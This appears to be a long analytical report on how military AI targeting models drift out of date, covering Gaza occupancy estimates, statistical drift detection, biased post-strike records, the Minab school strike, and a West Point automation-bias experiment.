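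Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, which relays press reports, gives the method step by step. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. An automatic system estimated the number of active phones in each sector from signals at the phone towers and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

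estimated occupants = pre-war residents × (phone activity now ÷ phone activity before the war).

In October 2023, journalists at a command headquarters in Beersheba saw a map coloured by how much of each sector's population had left, according to Human Rights Watch. Israeli officers told them that the map helped the army decide which actions and weapons to use in each place.

A hypothetical building had 40 residents before the war, and phone activity in its sector has fallen to 25%. The formula gives 40 × 0.25 = 10 people. But if power cuts have silenced half of the phones still in the sector, half the residents, or 20 people, are still there. If 15 displaced relatives have also moved in, the true figure is 35. An estimate of 10 would meet the limit Israel set in November 2023 for strikes on low-ranking militants, but 35 would exceed even the 20 it allowed in October.

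The relatives' phones would hardly change the estimate. Gaza's 2.3 million people are spread over 620 sectors, an average of about 3,700 in each. Fifteen extra people with working phones would raise a sector's activity by about 0.4 percentage points. The formula would spread that rise across all the sector's buildings, so the estimate for the house where the relatives are staying would go up by less than a fifth of a person.

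According to Human Rights Watch, Israel cut the power lines into Gaza, the only power station stopped for lack of fuel, and the phone network suffered massive damage. Even before the war there were only 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, fewer than one for every two residents, so a mother with four small children might count as one phone or none. The formula's starting figures may also have been wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found population figures for each of the 620 blocks in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. They were consistent with a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used them for. If the formula started from those figures, it left out everyone born since the census, who make up more than a quarter of the population according to Just Security.

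Assuming even evacuation causes errors that don't depend on phones. Suppose two buildings each had 40 residents, and everyone left one while everyone stayed in the other. The formula counts 20 people in each, so the total is right but each building's count is off by 20. The errors are also unlikely to be random across the buildings that were hit. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel used a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a certain place, reportedly often a family home. A house where a man has just come home is more likely than its neighbours to have his family in it.

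Such estimates can be very accurate. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month, while intelligence reports put it at 1,400. German records later showed 245. The method worked because the factories kept numbering tanks the same way. In Gaza, the war broke the link between phones and people. A Just Security article anticipates the military's argument that in the first weeks a rough estimate was better than none, which may be true of some strikes. The article responds that Israeli drones could watch any building in Gaza within minutes, and that the military rarely counted the dead afterwards, so officers couldn't tell how wrong the estimates were.

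The method was still in use in 2025, according to two unnamed intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025). They said the army marked a neighbourhood green when it calculated that no more than 20% of the residents remained, and that a house of ten would then count as two people. One said his unit's whole area in Khan Younis was green although many people clearly still lived there. The article also reports that the army bombed a school where three times as many people died as it had estimated were inside. The formula can't give a sensible figure for a school, which had no residents before the war, and the article doesn't explain where the estimate came from. The military had not replied to the magazine's request for comment at publication. The magazine's sources also said that most of the civilian deaths came from permissive rules, not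 miscounting. If so, a better formula would have made the records more accurate but might not have prevented the strikes.

### Aid convoys and protected emblems

Some categories may be missing from the training data. The Geneva Conventions protect people and vehicles that carry the red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and aid agencies add their own logos. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in 2026, argues that these markings "appear to be absent" from military training sets, or that the models treat them as background, and that tests don't check for them. The wording is cautious because outsiders can't inspect the data, but the article establishes that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers.

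Aid workers can also look like soldiers to a model. They travel in organised convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, and store supplies in guarded compounds. They also use radios heavily and talk regularly to armed groups. A model whose only categories are "military convoy" and "civilian car" would have to put an aid convoy into one of them.

The article's examples are weaker than this reasoning. It suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged two cars after their occupants loaded water containers, one in Kabul in 2021 and one in southern Lebanon in 2023, but it concedes that outsiders cannot know. Kraus writes that the Kabul strike took place without help from Maven. People made the mistake in Kabul, so teaching software to recognise water jugs would not have prevented it.

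Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests in which a model must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders certify, before using a system, that someone has checked it against local aid groups and civilian conditions. Both seem worth doing, but a model that passes on all 200 test images could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5%. The images also have to come from the sensor the army will use. A one-metre emblem is only about three pixels wide in MSTAR's 0.3-metre-resolution radar images, and paint probably makes little difference to a radar echo anyway.

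Fighters may misuse emblems, as the article acknowledges, but the attacker's duties to civilians remain, as they do with human shields. Engineers also need to make sure that the model treats an emblem as a sign that a vehicle is protected, but doesn't treat a missing emblem as a sign that it is military. Many local volunteers drive unmarked cars, and that mistake would put them in more danger than before.

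### Comparing the place and time of training with those of use

An assessor can make most of this comparison on paper. The engineers should be able to describe the training data, but they may never have seen the area, so someone who has been there recently should describe current conditions. Where the two descriptions differ, the old test score no longer applies unless tests on cases from the area confirm it.

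| Compare | Ask about the training data | Ask about the place of use |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Which countries, ground cover and building types does it include? | What is behind and around the objects there? |
| Season and hour | Which months and times of day does it cover? | Is there snow, fog, bare trees or low sun? |
| Sensor | Which sensor, resolution and viewing angles? | How far is each expected angle from the nearest one in training? |
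| Objects | Which categories can the model choose from? | What is there that fits none of them, such as ambulances, aid convoys or wrecks? |
| Proportions | What share of the vehicles was military? | What share is military now? |
| Daily life | Was there a curfew, a harvest or a school term? | Have people fled, moved in with relatives or lost power? |
| Background records | What is the date of the census, map or phone data? | What has changed since that date? |
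| Age | When did someone collect the newest example? | What has happened in the war since then? |

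## Measuring whether a model in use is still right

Comparing training conditions with present ones shows where an old test score no longer applies, but not how far the model's accuracy has fallen. Measuring that requires recent cases with correct answers to compare with the model's output. Engineers can do part of this work before the model goes into use by dividing their existing archive differently.

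### Splitting the archive by date

The random split that Colijn and Podar describe as common practice spreads every period across the training and test data. Suppose an archive runs from 2019 to 2024 and engineers hold back every fifth file. For a held-back file from March 2022, the training data then includes files from February and April 2022, from the same staff, under the same limits and perhaps about the same building. The model could score well even if practice had changed every year, as long as something in the files revealed the year. A split by date, with training on files through 2022 and testing on files from 2023 and 2024, is closer to real use, where every new case is later than the training data.

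No military seems to have published a test of whether a model trained on its past targeting files can predict later decisions. Court rulings are the nearest public parallel, because they have dates, written facts and known outcomes. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling trained simple models on the text of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, leaving out the judges' reasoning. They balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time. Each model predicted whether the court had found a violation of one article of the human rights convention. When cases from all years were mixed together, average accuracy across nine articles was 75%. On cases later than the training data, it was between 58% and 68%.

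The later-case tests used the three articles with the most cases, where models trained and tested on mixed years had reached 77% accuracy. In most of these tests, the models were trained on cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014–15 or 2016–17, and they did worse when the gap was longer. A smaller training set doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers cut the mixed-year training data to the same size. Their test with a ten-year gap is harder to interpret, because ending the training data in 2005 left only 112 cases for one article instead of 356.

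The same researchers gave a model only the judges' surnames, and it was right 65% of the time. A targeting model could similarly learn to recognize which staff a file came from by a unit code or a habit of phrasing. With a random split, this would raise the model's test score, but the pattern is useless once that staff has rotated home.

A case file can contain the decision that the model is supposed to predict. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the first machine-learning study of the European Court of Human Rights, from 2016, let its model read the judges' legal discussion, which sometimes states the verdict. A strike file can have the same fault if someone added a note after the strike. The 2016 study also split its 584 cases at random into training and test sets, which *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) calls less realistic than splitting them by date.

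More recent work finds larger losses. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) used about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial rulings from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021) and during the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Models predicted whether a court granted a claim, partly granted it or dismissed it, and were scored by macro-F1, which is out of 100 and counts the three outcomes equally. The largest model, trained on pre-war rulings, scored 68.2 on pre-war test cases and 41.0 on rulings from the invasion period, a loss of 27.2 points.

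Part of that loss has nothing to do with the age of the model. A copy of the same model trained on rulings from the invasion scored only 59.1 on other rulings from the invasion, so the wartime cases are harder to predict. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

(68.2 − 59.1) + (59.1 − 41.0) = 9.1 + 18.1 = 27.2.

Harder cases account for about nine points and the outdated training data for about 18. An assessor can separate the same two effects in a targeting model by training a new copy on recent files and testing it and the current model on the same recent cases. If the new copy does just as badly, newer data of the same kind won't help.

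Ovcharov also found that the test detects change only when a model is run on cases later than its training data. Smaller models trained on rulings from the invasion scored 69.3 on pre-war cases, better than their 60.3 on rulings from their own period. He explains this by saying that new law mostly adds to old law, so recent rulings still contain the older rules, while pre-war rulings can't contain wartime ones. The smaller pre-war model's score fell most on dismissed claims, which he attributes to new grounds for dismissal under martial law. If the same is true of targeting files, an old model would be weakest on recently introduced reasons for refusing a strike.

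The study is a preprint by a single author, and a program extracted the outcomes from the text, probably with some errors. He also used equal numbers of the three outcomes in the two later periods, so the scores don't reflect any change in how often courts grant claims. Still, a much simpler word-counting method lost about as much (27.9 points) in his earlier work, which suggests the loss isn't specific to one type of model.

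A single score for the whole test period can hide a decline in performance. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) tested programs that find relevant earlier cases for the European Court of Human Rights and reported results for each year from 2018 to 2022. The trained programs declined more in the later years than a keyword search did. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the damages that court awards, splits its cases by judgment date and also reports separate results for the 1,897 test cases that least resemble earlier ones. An assessor should ask for results by date and for the least familiar cases, since a new kind of target may make up only a small part of the test data.

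### Scoring each rule separately

A test by date can still hide a change of standard if most of its cases fall under one rule. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. A new Civil Code had replaced several older laws in 2021, but disputes over earlier events often still fell under the old ones. The models had to pick the provisions that applied and the right version of each. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old laws. If 95% of a test set fell under the new code, a model that scored 80% on those cases and 20% on the rest would get 77% overall, which would hide its low score on old-law cases.

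These were general language models, not models fitted to past decisions, and they leaned towards the newer law, whereas a model with a frozen standard would lean towards the older one. But when Huang and colleagues asked directly which version of the law a provision came from, the models were right at least 88% of the time, yet they didn't apply the right version to a case. Hints about the timing of the law raised one model's old-law score from about 13% to only about 50%. So asking a language model to state the current limit on civilian deaths doesn't test whether its recommendations follow that limit.

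The engineers need to know which rule governed each old file. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the law that Thai courts had cited with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 67.1% of 51,566 Supreme Court decisions going back to 1935, the cited law had changed since the decision. The same was true of 23.3% of decisions by a newer specialised appeal court. A change in the text doesn't always change the outcome, so fewer of the decisions would be wrong today. To make the same comparison for targeting limits, the engineers would need the dated orders.

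Splitting an archive into training and test data cannot reveal a change that came after its last file. To cover that period, engineers have to record predictions before anyone knows the answers. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that does this for the European Court of Human Rights. It predicts the outcome of pending cases, often many years before the ruling, and later shows each prediction beside the court's decision. A military could run a new targeting model for a few weeks without showing its recommendations to the staff, then compare them with the decisions the staff made as usual. This adds little work, because the staff have to make those decisions anyway, but it has to happen before they start seeing the model's output.

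### Alarms on the inputs

Engineers often monitor a model in use with drift detectors, statistical alarms that go off when recent data differ from those of a reference period. The simplest kind checks only the model's inputs, so it doesn't require the correct answers.

A common one is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether new loan applicants still resemble the old ones. Engineers sort cases into bins and compare the share of cases in each bin during the reference period, p, with the recent share, q:

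PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p).

Each term is zero when the two shares match and positive when they differ in either direction. For a vehicle detector, the bins could be what lies behind the vehicle:

| Background | Reference share p | Recent share q | (q − p) · ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.102 |
| Trees | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Buildings | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.241 |

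By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This result would fall just below the upper threshold, even though the share of vehicles among buildings has doubled. The thresholds also don't depend on the number of cases. With ten bins, a large reference set and only 100 recent cases, chance alone produces a value of about 0.09 on average.

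The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits quantities such as viewing angle and needs no bins. For every angle x, it compares the share of reference images at or below x with the share of recent images at or below x, and takes the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|.

With n reference images and m recent ones, a gap above roughly 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m) would arise by chance one time in 20. For 10,000 reference images and 400 recent ones, that limit is about 0.07. If 30% of the reference images and 45% of the recent ones came from angles below 30°, the gap would be at least 0.15 and the alarm would fire. With 100,000 images on each side, the limit falls to 0.006, and the alarm will fire for differences that don't affect the model.

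Both tests can be useful after a change of battlefield, because a new camera or a move from fields to towns shows up in the inputs within hours, well before anyone has checked the model's mistakes. But an alarm doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, because the model may handle the new scenes well. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is still accurate either. If an enemy moves ammunition in bakery vans without changing how many vans are on the road, the images look the same as before.

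No detector of this kind can detect a pure change of standard. The facts of the cases stay the same, so P_new(X) = P_old(X), and the model f is also the same. The inputs X and the outputs f(X) therefore keep the same distribution. Any statistic calculated from them will behave as it did in the reference period, and its alarm will go off only by chance. More sensitive tests or more data can't change this. If planners respond to a new limit by altering their proposals, the inputs do shift, but the alarm is then detecting the planners' reaction, which would be smaller if the staff followed the new rule less carefully.

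### Alarms on the errors

Another kind of detector watches the model's errors, so someone has to establish for each checked case whether the model was right. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each correct answer, but never goes below zero. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time when it entered service and the army wants to know if it falls to 85%. The score after check number t is

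S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t),

where w_t is +7 if the model was wrong and −1 if it was right. The weights come from the two error rates. An error is 1.5 times as likely at 15% as at 10%, while a correct answer is only slightly less likely, and the logarithms of those two ratios stand in a proportion of about 7 to 1. At the old error rate the score drifts down by 0.2 points a check (0.1 × 7 − 0.9), so it stays near zero. At the new rate it drifts up by 0.2 points a check (0.15 × 7 − 0.85).

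An alarm set at 50 points takes about 180 checks on average to detect the fall to 85%, and gives a false alarm about once every 1,700 checks. Setting it at 30 points would detect the fall sooner but cause more false alarms. The test suits a slow decline because it adds up weak evidence from many cases over time, whereas a monthly percentage uses only that month's cases.

The test depends entirely on the answers people give it. When the standard has changed, the facts found after a strike may not show an error. For example, the limit above which a higher command must decide may have fallen to two expected civilian deaths. If the model then approves a strike with an estimate of four, and four civilians die, the assessment will confirm the estimate. An error detector that compares estimates with deaths will record a correct answer, although a higher command should have made the decision.

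### What an army learns after a strike

Even basic facts about past strikes are hard to get. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examined more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, sued the Pentagon for the records and visited many of the strike sites. The military had judged just over 200 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

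The military mostly relied on aerial video, often only seconds or minutes long, taken to see whether the weapon had hit the target. Such footage doesn't show people inside a collapsed building. Officials visited the site to investigate in only one of the 1,300 cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only one more. More than half of the rejections were because the military found no record of a strike in the area, but the records were unreliable. One officer wrote that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes."

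A rejected report is therefore very weak evidence that nobody died. Engineers who labelled "not credible" reports as "no civilian harm" would be training or testing their model on wrong answers. A review's outcome could depend on one officer's persistence. In a review of a February 2017 strike in Mosul, the officer first had only a few seconds of video, which showed no casualties. He got the full footage after several requests, and it showed civilians in the blast. He wrote that without it he would have found insufficient evidence.

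The answers also come late. The military rejected a report that a strike on an electricity substation in Mosul in April 2015 had killed dozens of people, citing discrepancies in the witness accounts. Khan visited the site for a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation with Anand Gopal and established that at least 18 civilians had died. The military accepted the report in 2018, three years after the strike. A model in use in 2015 would have gone through several versions before its error record included the strike.

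The errors that come to light are also not typical of the errors that happen. Hathaway and Khan set the military's records against what Times reporters found at strike sites:

| | Military's records | Sites the reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents where misidentifying civilians as fighters played a part | 4% | 17% |
| Incidents that killed or injured children | 27% | 62% |
| Share of all casualties from strikes that set off further explosions | nearly a third | half |

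At the sites reporters checked, the civilian toll was nearly double the one the military had acknowledged. The reporters could not choose their sites at random, so the right-hand column may overstate how common each problem was across the campaign. But the military's figures are consistently lower because it was best at spotting people who walked into the camera's view after the aircraft had released its weapon. These people featured in more than half of the cases it accepted but made up only 10% of the casualties it acknowledged. Engineers who judged a model by these records would learn a lot about passers-by but very little about mistaken identity, the error a model that identifies targets is most likely to cause.

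Some strike records contain false confirmations. In November 2016 a US task force near Raqqa thought that white bags in a walled compound held ammonium nitrate for bombs. It hit a lorry leaving the compound, saw what looked like secondary explosions, and took them as proof. It then got approval to strike three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions, and concluded that the site was probably a cotton gin. A data set compiled before that review would have listed the site as a confirmed bomb factory.

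Error detectors take longer to notice a change when many errors go unrecorded. If only one error in four comes to light, a rise in the real error rate from 10% to 15% appears as a rise from 2.5% to 3.75%. Detecting that takes about 1,100 strikes, instead of the 250 it would take if every error came to light. The share of errors that come to light can also change. If the army cuts the staff who investigate civilian harm, so that only one error in eight surfaces, the recorded rate falls to 1.9% even though the real rate has risen to 15%, and commanders would see an improvement. The United States has been cutting such staff since early 2025, so a fall in its recorded errors over that period would be little evidence of how well its models work.

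### When approvals become labels

Officers who have seen a model's recommendation are no longer giving a separate opinion, so their agreement is limited evidence that the model is still right. A military can check their agreement before the facts are known and without extra work, because they already review the model's recommendations every day.

Suppose the limit on expected civilian deaths falls from five to two, and the old model wrongly approves 150 of every 1,000 proposals. Reviewing officers who see its recommendations accept all 850 correct ones, along with 120 of the 150 wrong ones because they are busy or trust the system. They accept 970 in total, so the model appears to be 97% right. Officers who applied the new limit to the same proposals without seeing the recommendations would agree with the model on 85%.

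The error becomes harder to find when engineers retrain the model on these decisions. The new data contain 120 approvals and 30 refusals for the 150 proposals, so the retrained model gives such cases a score of about 0.8. If the system approves anything above 0.5, it will keep approving all of them. The engineers have used recent data, and a test on held-back cases will again show 97%. Splitting the data by date doesn't help either, because the officers saw the model's recommendations when they made the later decisions. The Ukrainian and European court rulings were useful for testing because the judges had reached them without seeing a prediction.

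With this threshold, retraining corrects the mistake only if officers overturn more than half of the wrong approvals. If they let through only 40% of them, the new data contain 60 approvals and 90 refusals, the score falls to 0.4, and the retrained model stops approving these proposals. An officer who overturns one in five might feel that he is supervising the system properly, but his objections don't change what the next version approves.

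Cases the model doesn't flag never get a label, so if it misses a new kind of military vehicle, retraining it on the labeled cases won't teach it to flag that vehicle.

Each stored decision needs a record of whether the person who made it had seen the model's output, and from which version. If these records are missing, an assessor should treat every decision made since the model entered service as possibly influenced by it.

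### How many fresh checks it takes

An independent check is a human judgment of a case made without seeing the model's output. Unlike the other measures, it works for a frozen standard, because the checker applies today's rule to the facts in the file and the result doesn't depend on what the strike turned out to hit. Only a check on actual cases shows whether the model's recommendations still follow the old rule, even if the army itself ordered the change.

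The number of checks depends on how small a change the army wants to detect. If a model is right in 90% of 300 randomly chosen cases, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points either way. This is about the best that a sample check like the one reported for Lavender could achieve. If a second sample of 300 came back at 87%, the model might not have changed at all.

Suppose instead that the army knows the model used to be right 90% of the time and wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts one false alarm in 20 tests and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. In the standard formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that match those two choices:

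n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250.

If the army checks one decision in 20, it will have made about 5,000 decisions by the time it has 250 checks. At 85% accuracy, 750 of those decisions would be wrong, 250 more than at the old rate, and the army would have checked only about 38 of the 750. At the 300 to 500 targets a day estimated for the war with Iran, 5,000 decisions would take 10 to 17 days if a model had a part in each.

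The figure of 250 is also optimistic, because it is correct only if the original 90% is exact, and that number usually comes from a sample too. If the army has to estimate both the old and the new accuracy, it needs about 540 checks for each. Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose each checker gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer the model gave. A model that is 90% right would then appear 82% right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and one that is 85% right would appear 78% right. The gap narrows from five points to four, and finding it takes about 600 checks instead of 250.

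Detecting a sharp change in the standard takes far fewer checks. If the limit drops from five deaths to two and 15% of the model's answers become wrong at once, 50 random checks would turn up seven or eight disagreements on average, with the model more permissive in every one. Extra checks on proposals near the old limit would reveal the change even faster. The army has to correct for those extra checks when it estimates the model's overall accuracy. If it checks one in four proposals near the limit and one in 40 elsewhere, each checked proposal near the limit counts as four and each of the others as 40. It still needs random checks across all proposals, because those can find a change nobody expected, such as a new category of person whom commanders no longer attack.

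The checks also have to include cases the model rejected or never flagged. Checkers need the raw intelligence, because a summary written by the system would carry over its interpretation of the facts. They also need a written copy of the current rule, since a checker who has spent a year approving the model's proposals may well have adopted the model's limit without noticing.

These checks take skilled people away from other work. If a proper check takes an analyst six hours, 250 checks take 1,500 hours, or 15 days for ten analysts working ten hours a day, and 600 checks take 36 days. Checking after the decision doesn't slow any strikes, but it can only measure the error and won't save the people in a wrongly approved building. Checking beforehand can stop a bad strike, but it gives up some of the speed that led the army to adopt the model.

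An army that finds this too expensive can check fewer cases, but a fall from 90% to 85% then takes longer to detect. If it checks one decision in 100, it takes 25,000 decisions to reach 250 checks. A commander should know this before relying on the model, because he could approve roughly 25,000 decisions before having good evidence that the model had got worse.

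## Who would notice that the model was out of date

An army at war may run few or no independent checks, in which case an out-of-date model is discovered only if someone notices it during their ordinary duties. At least eight kinds of people might notice, although armies divide the work differently and one person may fill two of these roles.

| Who | What they see | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
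| Operator | The model's suggestion and the image or record behind it | Seconds or minutes before a decision | One target |
| Analyst | Raw intelligence about a place or person | Up to years before a planned strike, minutes before a dynamic one | One target file |
| Military lawyer | The file, the casualty estimate and the current rules | Before approval | Nothing directly, but can advise against a strike |
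| Commander | A summary and a recommendation | At approval | The strike, and use of the system in his own command |
| Civilian-protection staff | Where civilians live, work and gather | During planning, if someone asks them | Nothing directly |
| Test office | Results of trials | Mostly before the system enters service | Nothing directly, but reports to people who can |
| Developer | Logs and outputs, where the customer allows it | After an update or a complaint | The next version |
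| Outside investigator | The site, survivors and public images | Days to years after a strike | Nothing directly |

Only the commander can take the system out of use, and he usually sees very little of how it reached its answer. The American strike on a school in Iran is the best-documented recent case of a wrong target getting past most of these people.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while it was in session. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They described many small mistakes that added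 up, rather than a single catastrophic decision.

The school's land was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Slovenian news report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* adds that the school had a website and a label on Google Maps.

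Bloomberg reported in June that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the main database. Kommersant's *Bloomberg рассказал об ошибках США, приведших к атаке на школу в Иране*, a Russian summary of that report, adds that the new information therefore never reached commanders.

A recent photograph would also have shown the mistake, but the staff who prepared the targets used seven-year-old satellite pictures in which the school did not appear, according to a June New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. A picture taken seven years before the strike would be from 2019, when the playground was already there, so the pictures may have been older than reported or too poor to show it.

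Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts prompting staff to re-verify outdated information, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Analysts couldn't update everything before the first strikes. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly beforehand, which left days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. Even if it worked round the clock for three days, an office that had to see every file would have had a little over four minutes for each.

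Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that what users think a tool does often comes to differ from what its contract provides.

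CNN's sources describe people who ignored alerts, while Bloomberg's describe people who were waiting for one. Both accounts can be true if the people who dismissed the alerts passed the file to others who never saw the alerts. Without a warning, the file would have looked to those others as if someone had checked it.

No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials also blamed a decision to keep the team out of planning. Its reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine, and included mapping a target's civilian surroundings. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts, but a review seems likely to have helped, since the school was on a public map.

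The number of dead is disputed. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The UN fact-finding mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave an early figure of at least 175. The New Arab cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, but Kommersant gives 168 as Iran's figure for everyone killed, so one of them has probably misread Iran's figure.

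Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike in Iran. By March, a preliminary inquiry also indicated US responsibility, and a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Trump publicly suggested that Iran had done it. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

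The full inquiry remains unpublished. By October its report had been nearly complete for months, and Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions meant to force its release. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given a cause.

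In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding, but Hindustan Times notes that it could support cases in international courts. The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding.

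On the public evidence, the school was hit because of an out-of-date record. Nobody has shown that a learned targeting model misread the site or applied an old standard to it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports officials saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, so the software may have moved the site up the list. But since the aim was to paralyse the Guard's navy, a program whose data listed the site as a Guard naval facility would have been right to rank it highly.

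The case still helps in judging models, because the same people would have to catch a model's mistake, and this mistake was unusually easy to see. It was visible from space, and an analyst had written it down seven years earlier. When a model gives a clinic too high a score, there is usually no such note.

### Operators, and an experiment with cadets

Operators work closest to the model's output and are well placed to see mistakes that show in a picture, such as a tractor marked as a rocket launcher. They are also the most exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

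Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for errors of commission. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 took part. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten partly hidden aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds.

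In most rounds, the cadet answered, then received advice and could change the answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. These people were 25 or younger and had attended university.

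The main results come from the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

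The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds in the second row, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience with it. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the 44.4% as cadets rejecting correct advice, but the figure is probably misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The reported total is 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer therefore appears to count as having rejected the advice.

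Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' caution, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task than the public, whose practice score was barely above chance. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the difference in caution. Cadets are a convenient stand-in for officers, but they weren't tired from a shift and had no commander waiting for a list.

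Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the tests still apply. But an out-of-date model has usually been tested extensively in the conditions of the earlier war, so the same habit would lead an officer to trust it too much.

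The cadets also spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, whereas an operator may use a model for a year. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People are therefore especially likely to keep following a model that was reliable until the rules changed.

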